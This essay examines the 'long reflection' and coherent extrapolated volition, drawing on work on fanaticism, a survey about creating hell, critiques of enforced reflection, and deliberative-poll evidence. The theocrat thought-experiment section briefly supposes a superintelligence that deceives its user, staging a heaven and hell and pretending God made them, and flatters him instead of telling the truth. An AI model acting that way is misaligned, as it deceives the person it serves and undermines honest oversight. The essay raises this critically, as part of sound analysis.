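One might hope that fanatics would eventually give up their fanaticism if nobody disrupted the period of reflection. Many proposals for making AI serve good ends depend on a similar hope. The best known is coherent extrapolated volition, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. An AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were "more the people they wished they were", and would then act on those wishes instead of their present ones. It would act only where the wishes it predicted for different people were "coherent", meaning that they largely agreed.

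This last condition offers some protection against a minority. If 5% of idealised people wanted to torture heretics and the other 95% objected, no coherent wish would support the torture. An AI that idealised the wishes of one ruler or a small group would not offer this protection.

Althaus and his co-authors call Yudkowsky's proposal largely outdated but use it to show a more general problem. The phrase "more the people they wished they were" leaves each person to define that ideal. Many people wish they were kinder or more patient, but a zealot may wish he were more devout, never wavered, and felt no pity for the enemies of God. An AI that granted his wish would make him more fanatical.

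A fanatic may also deny that learning more should change his beliefs. Someone who thinks that God has revealed the whole truth cannot expect to improve on it and sees any revision as heresy. According to the authors, fanatics seem to want most deeply to see their beliefs vindicated, and they try to change the world when it does not match those beliefs. Amir apparently killed Rabin partly to make the Torah's predictions come true. In an interview that Althaus quotes in his earlier note, Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, similarly says that people who would build an AI to promote their religion would not want it to help them question that religion.

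The argument is weaker than it looks, because Yudkowsky's conditions can conflict and the result depends on which the AI applies first. Suppose a man believes that God has commanded him to burn heretics and is ashamed of hesitating. If the AI first makes him the person he wishes he were, he becomes someone who doesn't hesitate and who ignores the information it gives him later. If it first shows him that there was no such command, and then asks what kind of person he would like to be, he may no longer want to burn anybody.

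The AI can predict, without the fanatic's permission, what he would want if he knew more. But if there are no moral facts, he can reject an idealised self who has lost his faith, just as Carlsmith's friend could reject a villainous one. Someone else would have to choose the order of the steps in his reflection, and would probably choose it because they already thought burning heretics was wrong.

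The authors concede that it might be possible to design a neutral way of learning, and that some fanatics might even agree to it. A believer who is sure he is right could expect more knowledge to vindicate him. But the authors doubt that this would work reliably, because fanatics are skilled at fitting contrary evidence into what they already believe, as Freeman did when his daughter failed to rise on the third day.

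Yudkowsky was more hopeful. He suggested that terrorists would need a good deal of intellectual humility to build a superintelligence that did what they intended. They might therefore see the danger of simply giving the machine a list of commandments, and instead aim it at deeper principles and the wishes of the whole world. Althaus and his co-authors answer that terrorists could steal the technology, and that fanatical regimes have built rockets and nuclear weapons without becoming any wiser.

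### A theocrat with an obedient superintelligence

In one thought experiment, the leader of a theocratic state obtains a superintelligent AI in 2040 that serves his preferences. He has overseen the torture and execution of thousands of people and sponsored terrorism around the world. He has also allowed the rape of female political prisoners before their execution, to make sure they go to hell.

If the AI follows the fanatic's orders, it will enforce his version of the religion with far more power than he has ever had. If it tries to tell him the truth, it will have to convince him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities, that his heroes were mostly wrong and that his enemies were mostly right. He would lose everything that gave his life meaning. The paper raises the possibility that an AI with his interests at heart would spare him this by changing the world to fit his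 beliefs. It speculates that such an AI might even build a heaven and a hell to make his scriptures come true, and pretend that God had made them.

Hearing the truth might well be bad for the leader, but this example conflates that with what he would want if he knew it. The AI could try to predict what he would want without telling him anything, much as a doctor tries to work out what an unconscious patient would choose. The leader allowed the rapes because of a belief about who goes to hell. If he knew that the belief was false, he would lose that reason and might be horrified by what he had done. Or he might go on hating the women who defied him and find another way to hurt them. Knowing that the truth would be painful for him is not enough to predict which he would do. The example is more convincing as a warning about an AI that aims to please its user, since flattery may please him more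 than the truth.

The blog post *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* defends a more hopeful guess about Putin's "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV). The author imagines Putin under no pressure to keep control of Russia, able to make himself wiser and to learn any fact he wanted. The author suspects that people who expect him to do terrible things even then are influenced by hostility to a political enemy, and assume that someone who is evil in some ways must be evil in all of them.

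This warning is reasonable, because rulers commit many cruelties to stay in power and would have less reason to if they were secure. But it is less reassuring about the theocrat, who thinks his cruelty is right. The imagined Putin also chooses what to learn, and a fanatic with the same freedom might avoid every fact that could trouble him.

### Malevolence

A sadist does not need an ideology to be cruel, so correcting his beliefs may not change him, just as it would not change the ideally coherent Caligula. Althaus uses "malevolence" for high levels of traits such as sadism, psychopathy, narcissism, Machiavellianism and spite. Malevolent people are generally self-centred, while many fanatics have fairly ordinary personalities and are willing to die for their cause. The serial killer Ted Bundy, for example, was malevolent but not an ideological fanatic.

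In his earlier note, Althaus points out that some people with these traits dislike their urges and would remove them if they could, while others regard empathy as weakness. If people became more the people they wished they were, as in Yudkowsky's formula, a sadist who dislikes his sadism would lose it, but one who is proud of it might become worse. Althaus and his co-authors think fanatics are more likely than malevolent people to endorse their harmful wishes. If so, reflection may be more likely to reform a reluctant sadist than a sincere and self-sacrificing fanatic.

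The authors say that leaders of fanatical movements almost always have strongly malevolent traits, and cite Hitler, Stalin, Mao and Pol Pot. Such a leader can use a creed to win devoted followers and make his cruelty look like a duty. If reflection exposed the creed's false premises, it might free the followers without changing the leader. That would still achieve a great deal, unless he could replace them with obedient machines.

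### A survey about hell

If people want their enemies to suffer forever only because they think God has arranged it, they should stop wanting it once they suppose he has not. Althaus and his co-authors tested a similar prediction in a survey of 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.

The researchers analysed answers from the 1,084 people who met their inclusion criteria. These people had passed two attention checks, said they had answered honestly, and given a valid age. The researchers also asked what share of humanity deserves an extremely happy life and what share deserves unbearable pain forever, and excluded anyone whose two answers added up to more than 110%.

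Participants rated their agreement with three statements on a seven-point scale. The first was that if there were no hell, people should create one to punish everyone evil with extreme and endless suffering. Another was that the world should have a system that would make deserving people feel unbearable pain forever, and the third was that the participant would create such a system if possible.

The researchers called participants "consistent and concerning" if they agreed with at least one of the statements (a rating of 5 or more), chose "Forever" when asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, and said that at least 1% of humanity, about 80 million people, deserves such pain forever. The table gives the range across countries for each statement.

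| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| We should create hell if it does not exist | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have a system of eternal pain | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

Far more people agreed with a single statement than met all three conditions. In Pakistan, 51% agreed with creating hell, 25% both agreed and chose "Forever", and 10.5% met all three conditions. The paper describes the Pakistan sample as its least reliable, since only 13% of the people who took the survey there met the criteria for inclusion.

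Careless answering probably does not explain the results. Someone answering at random would have met the three conditions about 4% of the time if the question about duration had ten options. Someone who chose the highest answer to every question would have said that 100% of humanity deserves happiness and 100% deserves eternal pain, and the researchers would have excluded them.

It is less clear whether people meant what they said. According to the paper, many respondents may have been hurrying to earn more per hour, read the question as "Evil people: Yay or boo?" and answered only to express disapproval. The paper also notes that the questions were abstract, that translations may have changed their meaning, and that people who take paid online surveys do not represent their countries. The samples were small too. If the 1,084 participants were spread evenly over the six countries, a result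 of 12% would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

Agreement with creating hell had a correlation of 0.25 with a measure of sadism and 0.26 to 0.37 with several questions about fanaticism, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. These correlations are modest, so many of the people who wanted a hell were probably not fanatics, and vice versa.

The main limitation of these answers as evidence about a long reflection is that participants gave them within minutes. Nobody made them think about what endless pain would be like, name the 80 million people, or consider that their own children might be among them. A researcher could put the same questions to people before and after several weeks of discussion, and the change would be better evidence of their considered values than either set of answers alone. But the authors add that hasty answers could matter a great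 deal if there is no reflection, because a ruler with a sufficiently powerful AI might be able to create a hell as easily as he could tick a box.

They also cite World Values Survey figures to show that many people who are not fanatics give little weight to evidence. Thirty percent of Americans said they would side with their religion if it conflicted with science. More than half of respondents in Iran and more than 90% in Pakistan agreed both that "whenever science and religion conflict, religion is always right" and that theirs was the only acceptable religion.

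Somebody can agree with both statements without hating anyone or wanting to use force. A Pakistani engineer who agrees might be thinking of evolution, and still trust science completely when he builds a bridge. Or he might think that religion and good science never conflict, so any apparent conflict must be the scientists' mistake. Still, the figures are a problem for anyone who expects a worldwide inquiry to start from shared rules of evidence, because in some countries most people may decide in advance that certain findings cannot count.

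### Actual fanatics and idealised ones

Althaus and his co-authors describe the fanatic as "essentially incorrigible". If incorrigibility is part of the definition, the claim that fanatics would resist reflection is trivially true, and anyone who changed his mind would never have been a fanatic. The claim would then be no evidence of how many such people exist.

One estimate is that 500 million to 1 billion people, or roughly 6 to 12% of humanity, could be classified as fanatics. It is based mainly on polls and mostly uses support for ideological violence as a proxy. Some of the poll questions set a looser standard. About 20% of American adults, for example, agree that God has called Christians to exercise dominion over all areas of American society, but they may hold the view lightly or give it up after a few years. If 800 million people met this loose standard and one in a hundred of them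 (an invented figure) could never change, there would be 8 million incorrigible fanatics. A long reflection would face a very different problem with 8 million incorrigible fanatics than with 800 million.

The authors themselves say that fanaticism is a matter of degree and that many fanatics can eventually reform. Followers are often ordinary people looking for meaning and certainty in a chaotic world. Others conform under pressure, or are opportunists who believe very little. A safe and prosperous society would change the circumstances of most of these people, and they might then change considerably too.

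The case is strongest about what fanatics would do during the reflection. They could wreck the process just by behaving as similar people have behaved before, whatever they might have wanted after a million years of thought. The claim that their values would survive such thought has much less support, because neither the history of atrocities nor a poll can show what people would want after reasoning well for a long time. The authors therefore say only that the idealised preferences of fanatics *might* lead to terrible outcomes. They also find it plausible that most people's idealised preferences would put truth first, though they think this may depend on the procedure.

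### Conquerors and well-meaning zealots

One commenter on the essay objected that people can commit atrocities without much ideology. He argued that the Mongols only wanted an empire and did not think their enemies were evil, so magically removing fanaticism would have prevented Hitler but not Genghis Khan. In his view, the real danger is an imbalance of power. He thought it safer to spread power widely than to look for a good person to hold it, because even a benevolent ruler's values might change.

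One of the authors replied that conquerors of this kind would at least be open to reflection and compromise, and would have no reason to make anyone suffer forever. Both points seem right. A conqueror without a creed could end a long reflection, but he might also let it continue once he had his empire. The same reader pointed out that the early Mongol Empire was religiously tolerant. A victorious fanatic would be much less likely to let people keep discussing whether he was right.

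Other readers thought that the paper gave too little attention to people who consider themselves reasonable. In 1965 and 1966, the Indonesian army and its allies killed at least 500,000 people in a purge of communists, with encouragement from the United States, which presented itself as the defender of freedom. One author agreed that this was among the worst atrocities of the century, but blamed a fanatical anti-communism that violated liberal principles. Another reader answered that Marxists excuse communist crimes in much the same way. Either way, the American officials involved are unlikely to have described themselves as fanatics.

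The same worry applies to people who care about the very distant future. One reader warned that a dogmatic person could calculate that an almost infinitely valuable future justifies any means now. Althaus and his co-authors accept that effective altruism runs some risk of becoming fanatical. The organisers of a long reflection will probably believe that an enormous amount depends on it, since that is the main reason to hold one. If they came to see their opponents as threats to everything of value, they would be better placed than any outside movement to take over the process.

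## The case against holding such a period at all

Some critics think a long reflection would go badly even if no fanatic took part and its organisers meant well. To keep the future open, somebody would have to stop people from doing things they strongly wanted to do, perhaps for longer than any state has lasted. They expect people to think worse about morality under this restraint and doubt anyone would ever lift it.

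### Who would stop everyone else

The economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, points out that irreversible change is common. People's small choices are correlated, and within a few decades they can add up to a change so broad that reversing it would be extremely hard, even if possible in principle. Nobody chose, for example, to make hundreds of millions of people dependent on cars, but no government could now undo this quickly or cheaply. Preventing all such change for centuries would require much stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing a few specific disasters such as nuclear war or pandemics. Hanson thinks such coordination would deserve the name "world government".

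Ord calls this kind of criticism a straw man. In a comment on Wei Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), an essay about human failings, he writes that neither he nor MacAskill proposed banning all new technology until the reflection ended. He would delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading across the galaxy, until people had made sure that the risk was low or unavoidable. He is also wary of formalizing the process, which he sees as continuing the messy way philosophy, politics, religion and civil society have improved moral views over thousands of years.

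On this account, ordinary life would continue. But if people are free to keep changing how they raise children, worship and do business, those changes may settle some moral questions before anyone has thought them through. Ord could answer that a society can abandon a religion or a form of marriage within a few generations but cannot recall a fleet that left a thousand years ago. This is a good answer as long as later people would still want to go back, but a broad enough change might alter their values so that they wouldn't.

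Even a short list of forbidden steps would need strict enforcement, because one group could end the period for everybody. Suppose 1,000 groups can send settlers to the stars, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year. Over 10,000 years, at least one of them will almost certainly go. To keep the risk below 10%, each group's chance would have to be about one in 100 million a year.

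Felix Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020), argues that groups would become more likely to abandon the reflection early as they considered what others might do. Suppose a group values a completed reflection at 100, reaching the stars first at 60, and watching someone else get there first at 0. It should wait only if it thinks there is more than a 60% chance that everyone else will. If each of 1,000 other groups is 99.9% likely to wait, the chance that they all do is about 37%, so the group should leave at once. The others can make the same calculation. Stocker compares this to the Allies' decision to develop nuclear weapons in case the Axis powers did so.

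Stocker concludes that if everyone knew it was selfishly rational to break the agreement, everyone would know that it could not last. That is too strong, because the agreement could hold if people trusted one another enough. If each group were 99.99% likely to wait, the chance that all of them did would be about 90%, and waiting would be the better choice. Stocker thinks only authoritarian institutions could assure people that others would wait, over some 500 generations who would mostly be making sacrifices for people they would never meet.

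### Deciding too much in advance

Any such authority would have to exist before the reflection began, but people would want to reflect on whether to create it. Stocker's main example is nuclear war. The danger comes more from politics than from the technology, so ending it permanently might take a world government, or a single power with all the weapons. He sees the same difficulty in MacAskill's suggestion that people might enhance their intelligence before reflecting, since they could hardly undo the enhancement if they later thought it a mistake. EA Forum Wiki states the general objection that if people cannot gain security without giving up options, it may make little sense to treat security and reflection as separate stages.

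One reader of *The Precipice* raised a similar worry with Ord. Nick Bostrom has suggested that a world full of dangerous technologies might need far more preventive policing and global governance. The reader feared that such a system could become a permanent tyranny or lock in such extreme caution that people stopped thinking freely. And if making AI safe required choices that were hard to reverse, people would need some idea of what to value before they had reflected.

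In his comment on Dai's essay, Ord says he still thinks his order is roughly right, with people dealing with current dangers and developing good defences against new ones before they settle down to think, though he admits this is a simplification. He also says he imagined the period coming before superintelligence, when people would reflect with the help of narrower and safer tools, much as they now use Wikipedia or programs that prove theorems.

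Postponing superintelligence until after the reflection would remove the worry that someone must choose its values beforehand. But it would make enforcement harder. The authority would have to prevent anyone from building a superintelligence for thousands of years, and a group could probably hide a computer more easily than a starship.

Stocker adds that the arrangement might bias the people who did the thinking. If Aristotle defended slavery because his society depended on it, philosophers who owed their leisure to a world government might defend world government. And if people could reach the period only by creating and then destroying trillions of conscious AI systems, philosophers would have a strong motive to conclude that those systems had never mattered. Dependence doesn't always have this effect, as Britain's turn against the slave trade shows. But Britain had rivals and critics abroad,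 and a world government would have none.

### Why it might never end

Hanson expects a long period of restraint to change what people want. If they spent centuries in a world that allowed only the changes needed for philosophical discussion, many would come to see a static world as proper and even ideal. If ending the period required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every proposal, and the period might continue forever. People have spent most of their history in societies that changed very slowly, so they might find this bearable, which would make the period easier to sustain but also harder to end.

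The choice of voting rule involves a similar trade-off. Suppose that 100 regions each have a veto, and that each is 95% likely to agree to a proposal to end the period. All of them would agree less than 1% of the time, and repeating the vote every decade would not help much if the same few regions always refused. If only two-thirds of them had to agree, the proposal would almost certainly pass, but people could then make an irreversible choice that a third of the world thought terrible.

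A veto would be most dangerous if people were waiting for the lasting consensus on moral truth that Ord has said he wants. Stocker thinks some moral disagreements would probably outlast any amount of reflection, in which case that consensus would never come. He follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that some genuine values are incompatible, so no single way of organising society is best. Stocker's example is that nobody in 2,000 years has built a state on the classical ideal without systematically violating Christian morality. He also suspects that people able to spend 10,000 years on a shared philosophical project might never want to stop.

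Ord's looser version does not need a closing vote, because people would assess radical steps one at a time and adopt those that seemed worth the risk. But the assessors could veto each step, and they could hardly call settling the galaxy low-risk until they had answered the moral questions that made it risky. Another solution would be a fixed end date that only a large majority could postpone. The period would then be much less likely to last forever, but it might end before anyone had learned anything.

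### Thinking without competition

In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson also asks whether global governance is enough like open competition to keep improving. His examples include the nuclear industry, where strong regulation greatly raised costs and limited what the technology could achieve, and past empires, which seem consistently to rise and then fall. Under a single authority, a bad rule might last because nobody could see a neighbour doing better without it.

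Hanson came to worry more about a competent world government with bad values, which he describes in the later *Beware Competent World Govt*. Such a government could hold everyone to the same moral mistake indefinitely, whereas a decaying one might lose the power to do so.

In *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, the pseudonymous writer Larks (2022) applies the argument about competition to moral thinking. People may adopt an idea because it helps them understand the world, but also because it is fun to believe, makes them look good or protects them from being shunned. War, commerce and the need to survive put groups with badly wrong ideas at a disadvantage. Larks expects that without those pressures, the worse reasons for belief would take over. As evidence, Larks says that political dogma has become much more entrenched in universities, where careers depend on colleagues' opinions,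 than in businesses, which have to make a profit.

Larks also thinks that a society without economic growth would argue about morality dishonestly. Growth can make most people better off together. Without it, one group can gain only at another's expense, so people put their effort into politics and use moral arguments to justify a conclusion they have already chosen, that they should get a larger share.

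The argument about growth seems stronger than the one about competition. Competition mostly tests beliefs about what works. A firm that misjudges its customers loses money, but a plantation may profit greatly from treating people as property. Larks anticipates this objection and replies that practical work teaches habits people can also use in ethics, such as following a chain of logic and staying open to new arguments. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Larks mentions that Japan shut out most of the world for a long period without producing any great advance, but Japan was not trying to improve its moral philosophy, and the comparison between universities and businesses rests on impressions.

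In a comment on the essay, Lukas Gloor suggests that people who no longer had to compete for status might think more carefully about morality. They might also adopt more extreme values, because they would not have to find the motivation to live by them in everyday circumstances.

MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* suggests a milder form of competition, in which societies try different ways of living and people can move between them fairly freely. Their movements would give some evidence about which societies were better. Larks objects that a society may attract people while depending on other societies. A country whose citizens have no children, for instance, can survive only by taking in people raised in a slightly less pleasant one. MacAskill also thinks the world might need to limit any one country's population so that it could not conquer the rest. The most attractive country might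 then have to close its borders, and migration would no longer show which societies people preferred, though a long queue of applicants would still be some evidence.

Larks admits it is unclear whether the proposal forbids growth, and Ord's version seems to allow it. Allowing growth would remove much of the objection for a while. If energy use grew by 2% a year from its present level, humanity would need the Sun's entire output after about 1,500 years. A reflection of a few centuries could therefore avoid stagnation, but one of 10,000 years could not rely on growth of this kind.

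### More time with the same flaws

Dai wants humanity to wait too, but thinks "long reflection" is a misleading name because it suggests that people only lack time to think. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai argues that people are too flawed to build or oversee very powerful AI, or to have it carry out their wishes. Every major moral theory has serious problems. People are bad at philosophy and long-range strategy, and don't realise how bad. They treat morality as a competition for status, which in most places discourages careful thought, and flattery, hero worship or a plausible argument can easily mislead them. Dai picked these flaws because they seem hard to fix even with help from AI.

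More thinking might not help if everyone shares the same error. Suppose that each attempt to answer a moral question is off by a random amount, typically 10 units, plus a shared error of 3 units. A single attempt will typically miss by about 10.4 units, the average of 100 attempts by about 3.2, and the average of 10,000 by about 3.0, because averaging reduces only the random error. An AI could make the 10,000 attempts in an afternoon, but it might repeat the shared error if it had learned from people what counts as a good argument.

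It is unclear how large the shared error is. Dai's evidence includes FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder wanted to do as much good as possible and went to prison for fraud. Dai thinks the founder assumed he was good at philosophy and strategy. One commenter replies that the case looks more like dishonesty and bad incentives. Ord is very sympathetic to Dai's position but is not sure how to make "humans are bad at philosophy" into a meaningful statement.

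Ord sees the two proposals as parts of the same thing. Dai's hope is that people have somehow become better over a very long time, and may continue to do so if nobody gains the power to stop them permanently. Ord says this is almost exactly how he sees the long reflection, and he treats the flaws Dai lists as things people would have to fix along the way. But he is more optimistic than Dai, and thinks that if people remove the traps and keep going long enough, ideally for thousands of years, they should succeed. Dai thinks the flaws are themselves a trap. People might drift towards the wrong values early on, or become overconfident and stop too soon, so humanity would not be secure until it had largely corrected them.

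Both of them rely on past moral progress, which Dai calls mysterious, so the cause of that progress matters. One commenter on the essay attributes much of it to technology, since machines made slaves less useful and video made it riskier for public figures to behave badly. The same commenter sees the treatment of animals as a sign that people have not changed much on a deeper level. Another commenter thinks progress came from a large network of people with different blind spots who pointed out one another's errors, and warns that a few similar AI systems could come to dominate that network. If that commenter is right, using AI to speed up reflection might weaken the mutual correction that made it work.

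### A reflection that lasts a few days

Stocker thinks the best answer to his worries about enforcement is that the reflection might be short. He cites an estimate that all the thinking humans have ever done comes to about 10³⁶ computations, and that a computer the size of a planet could perform 10⁴² every second. Such a computer could repeat the mental work of human history in a millionth of a second. If moral questions can be answered by computation, a reflection might take a few days.

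In such a short time, people would not get used to a static world and the economy would not stagnate. Anyone who wanted to break away would also have little time to do it. The chance that any of the 1,000 groups in the earlier example leaves within ten years is about 1%.

But somebody would still have to control the computer, choose what to ask it and decide when it had finished. Everyone else would have days instead of centuries to object, so a shorter reflection could make it easier for a small group to entrench its values. Stocker points out that people would also have to build the computer first, and might make irreversible mistakes building it. A compressed reflection would probably require the superintelligence that Ord wanted to postpone. And if Dai is right, people would carry their shared errors into the reflection.

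### Leaving for the stars while still thinking

Viatopia does not require a separate period, so nobody has to decide when to end one. But people would still disagree about whether society was on course for a very good future, and somebody would have to settle that before changing course. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues that both viatopia and the long reflection sound liberal in the abstract but risk becoming illiberal in practice. It also argues that markets and democracy could still handle many of the same problems in the far future, because markets bring together scattered information and democracies can correct errors and accommodate reasonable disagreement. Relying on them would spread power more widely, but many voters can make the same mistake, and they often neglect those who cannot vote, such as animals.

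Larks would let humanity grow and settle other galaxies while it reflected. Nobody would then have to stop ships from leaving, and separate settlements could try different ways of living. But those settlements would make the irreversible choices that the long reflection was supposed to prevent. Forethought's *a nightwatchman on every probe* describes how settled star systems could slowly drift apart in their values, and how some might adopt something as bad as factory farming. If defence is much easier than attack at such distances, nobody outside could stop them. If people settled a billion galaxies with a million star systems in each, and only one system in a billion went badly wrong, there would still be a million such systems.

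Each ship could carry rules that its passengers were unable to change, but someone would have to choose those rules before departure, which brings back the problem of deciding too much in advance. Little work exists on how people could keep reflecting together across such distances. Aldred, who thinks it plausible that humanity should start expanding before the reflection is over, looked for readings on institutions whose members live light years apart and found only one that was even partly relevant.

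Expansion would also do less to prevent stagnation than Larks hopes. At 2% a year, 100 billion more suns would support only about another 1,300 years of growth, and settlers could not reach them fast enough to keep up that rate, because light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. Settling only the solar system would keep most of the benefit. It would provide the 1,500 years of growth calculated earlier, and people could still argue and correct one another's mistakes, because a message takes only hours to reach the outer planets, compared with about four years to reach the nearest star. Somebody would still have to stop anyone who tried to go further.

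## What deliberation has done to people's moral and political views

Much of the argument about a long reflection depends on what happens when people spend more time discussing what is right. Nobody can test this over 10,000 years, but political scientists have studied ordinary citizens who deliberated for a weekend, and moral philosophers do something similar throughout their careers. Citizens have sometimes moved closer together and sometimes further apart, depending on whom they talked to and how, while philosophers have hardly converged at all.

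### A weekend in Dallas

In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample of the public, bring those people together to discuss the issues, and then repeat the survey. This is meant to show what the public would think if it had the time and information to consider an issue properly. Participants read balanced briefing materials and talk in small groups with trained moderators. Each group agrees on questions to put to panels of experts who disagree with one another. Nobody votes or tries to reach a consensus, and participants give their final opinions in confidential questionnaires.

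*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes a large poll of this kind called "America in One Room". In September 2019, 526 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Each voter stayed in the same group of about 13. A control group of 844 voters answered essentially the same questions over the same period but saw no briefing materials and joined no discussions.

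The participants rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). On 26 of them, at least 15% of Democrats chose one end of the scale, at least 15% of Republicans chose the other, and most of the others with an opinion leaned towards their party's end. The researchers classed the parties as extremely polarised on these proposals. After the weekend, the two parties' average ratings were closer on 22 of the 26. On 19 of them, the parties had moved significantly closer or ended up on the same side. Averaged over all 26, the gap fell by nearly a quarter, from about 3.9 points to 3.0.

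People seem to have responded to what they heard rather than simply meeting in the middle. Both parties moved against a proposal to admit fewer refugees. Republican support fell from 65% to 34%, while Democratic opposition rose from 58% to 75%, so the parties ended up closer only because Republicans moved further. Support for a government-funded savings bond for every newborn child fell from 62% to 21% among Democrats and from 15% to 5% among Republicans. On the Green New Deal, a plan for large public investment in renewable energy and infrastructure, the parties moved slightly apart.

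Participants heard facts about cost, which worried many Democrats, but also stories about other people's lives. Many talked about relatives or acquaintances who were in the country illegally. Stanford News (2021) reports that attitudes shifted as people learned how a policy would affect others personally, and Larry Diamond, one of the researchers, said that participants had developed empathy. This kind of empathy would probably help farm animals and people who do not exist yet less, because they cannot speak for themselves.

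The participants also came to dislike each other less. On a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. The control group's ratings hardly changed. People with more extreme opinions tended to warm more. Among the ten Republicans who had chosen an end of the scale on at least 16 of the 26 proposals, the average rating of Democrats rose from 5 to 29. Ten is a small sample, and anyone who starts near the bottom of a scale has more room to rise than to fall. But 38 equally extreme Democrats also warmed to Republicans, from 8 to 24.

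Hatred of outsiders is one of the three marks of fanaticism, so it is encouraging that hostility can fall this much in three days. Fishkin and colleagues also cite a deliberative poll in Northern Ireland, after which Protestants and Catholics each came to see the other community as more trustworthy and more open to reason. But everyone who came to Dallas had agreed to spend a weekend talking to political opponents. A fanatic who thinks his opponents are evil would probably have declined the invitation, and the experiment cannot show whether attending would have changed him.

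It is also unclear how much of this was a change in moral views. The researchers asked about policies, and a Democrat who turns against the newborn bonds because they cost too much may value equality as much as before. Party averages can also move closer while disagreement within each party stays the same. The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 proposals where they had not been extremely polarised. These gaps were often smaller to begin with, but the result suggests that deliberation mainly reduced disagreements that party loyalty had widened.

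Follow-up surveys showed that some of the changes had faded, although participants' voting intentions still differed greatly from the control group's more than a year later. PolicyEd (2022), which publishes teaching material on public policy, says that people moderated their attitudes in the short run and asks students why they "ultimately went back to their old views". One obvious possibility is that they returned to the same friends, news and election campaigns that had helped to form those views.

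### Boulder and Colorado Springs

An earlier experiment had nearly the opposite result. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) put 63 Colorado citizens into groups, some from mostly liberal Boulder and others from mostly conservative Colorado Springs. All the groups discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Afterwards the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative, which widened the gap between the cities, but people within each group agreed more than before. The changes were more than a show of loyalty to the group, because even anonymous opinions became more extreme and more alike (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010, *When Deliberation Produces Extremism*).

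The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, one of the experimenters, had already described this pattern in *The Law of Group Polarization* (1999). He argues that deliberation tends to move a group towards a more extreme version of the view its members already lean towards. He gives two main causes. Members of a like-minded group hear many more arguments for their side than against it. They also compare themselves with one another, and those who want the group's approval shift their opinions to keep it.

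The imbalance of arguments can have an effect even when everyone reasons well. Suppose there are ten good arguments for a policy and ten against it. Each supporter knows three random arguments for it and one random argument against it, and each opponent knows the reverse. If six supporters pool what they know, they will have on average about 8.8 arguments for the policy and 4.7 against. Each began with two more arguments for than against and now has about four more, so each can reasonably become more confident. If three supporters meet three opponents instead, the group will have on average about 7.5 arguments on each side.

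Fishkin and his co-authors designed their poll to counter both causes. They assigned people to groups at random, gave them arguments on both sides, and never asked them to declare a final position in front of the others. The private questionnaires were probably not enough by themselves, since the anonymous answers in Colorado polarised too. The mixture of people and arguments is a more likely explanation, but the Dallas poll also had moderators, experts and a whole weekend, so comparing the two experiments cannot isolate one cause. Balanced information alone seems to do little, since people who received only information hardly changed their opinions when researchers separated the parts of earlier deliberative polls.

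A long reflection could reproduce the results of either experiment. If people spent it in one mixed conversation, they might behave like the voters in Dallas. If they sorted themselves into communities that shared their values, as people often do when they can move freely, each community might grow more extreme and take its members' agreement as a sign that it was right. This is a problem for the proposal to let separate societies try different ways of living, and a bigger one for settlements light years apart. Sunstein (2009) warns that a group that cuts itself off can discredit whatever outsiders say, and that extreme movements often develop in such enclaves.

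More time might help with one of the two causes. In the example above, a group of 60 supporters would together know almost every argument on both sides, and over several centuries even a small community would probably come across most of them. But people have to be willing to repeat the unwelcome arguments. Where doubters fear being treated as traitors, as they do in fanatical movements, the members of a community could together know all the arguments but hear only half of them discussed.

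Deliberation can also favour one side for reasons that have little to do with the merits. In *Deliberating About Dollars*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) studied more than 500 mock juries, with over 3,000 members, that had to decide how much a defendant should pay as punishment. The juries' awards were consistently higher than the amount their median member had favoured beforehand. The researchers concluded that arguments for a higher award are more persuasive than arguments for a lower one. Deliberation also made the awards more erratic, so the amount jurors agreed on depended more on which jury they were on. If a moral view has a similar rhetorical advantage, people could converge on it during a long reflection whether or not it was correct.

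### People who reflect for a living

If people disagreed about ethics mainly because they lacked time to think, professional philosophers should disagree much less than everyone else. In 2009 and 2020, PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research, asked philosophers which of three families of moral theory they accepted or leaned towards. Consequentialists judge acts by their outcomes, deontologists think that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best outcome, and virtue ethicists begin with what makes a person's character good.

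The 2009 survey covered 931 philosophers at 99 leading departments. In 2020 the organisers invited a much wider group of 7,685 philosophers, and 1,785 responded. To measure change, they compared the 2009 answers with the 2020 answers from 100 similar departments, and separately compared the answers of people who responded both times. The table gives the percentage who chose only one theory.

| Answer | Departments, 2009 | Departments, 2020 | Same people, 2009 | Same people, 2020 |
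|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 25.9 | 22.5 | 22.8 | 20.8 |
| Consequentialism | 23.6 | 21.3 | 29.4 | 23.7 |
| Virtue ethics | 18.2 | 18.2 | 16.0 | 18.7 |
| Anything else, including several theories or no answer | 32.3 | 38.0 | 31.8 | 36.8 |

Philosophers did not converge on any one of the theories between 2009 and 2020. In both years, two philosophers picked at random from those in the departments who chose exactly one theory had a 34% chance of having chosen the same one. With three theories, the lowest possible chance is 33%. The rise in the last row may be partly an artefact, because the 2020 questionnaire made it easier to endorse more than one answer. It may also mean that a few more philosophers now think each theory is partly right, which would be a kind of convergence, though not on any one view.

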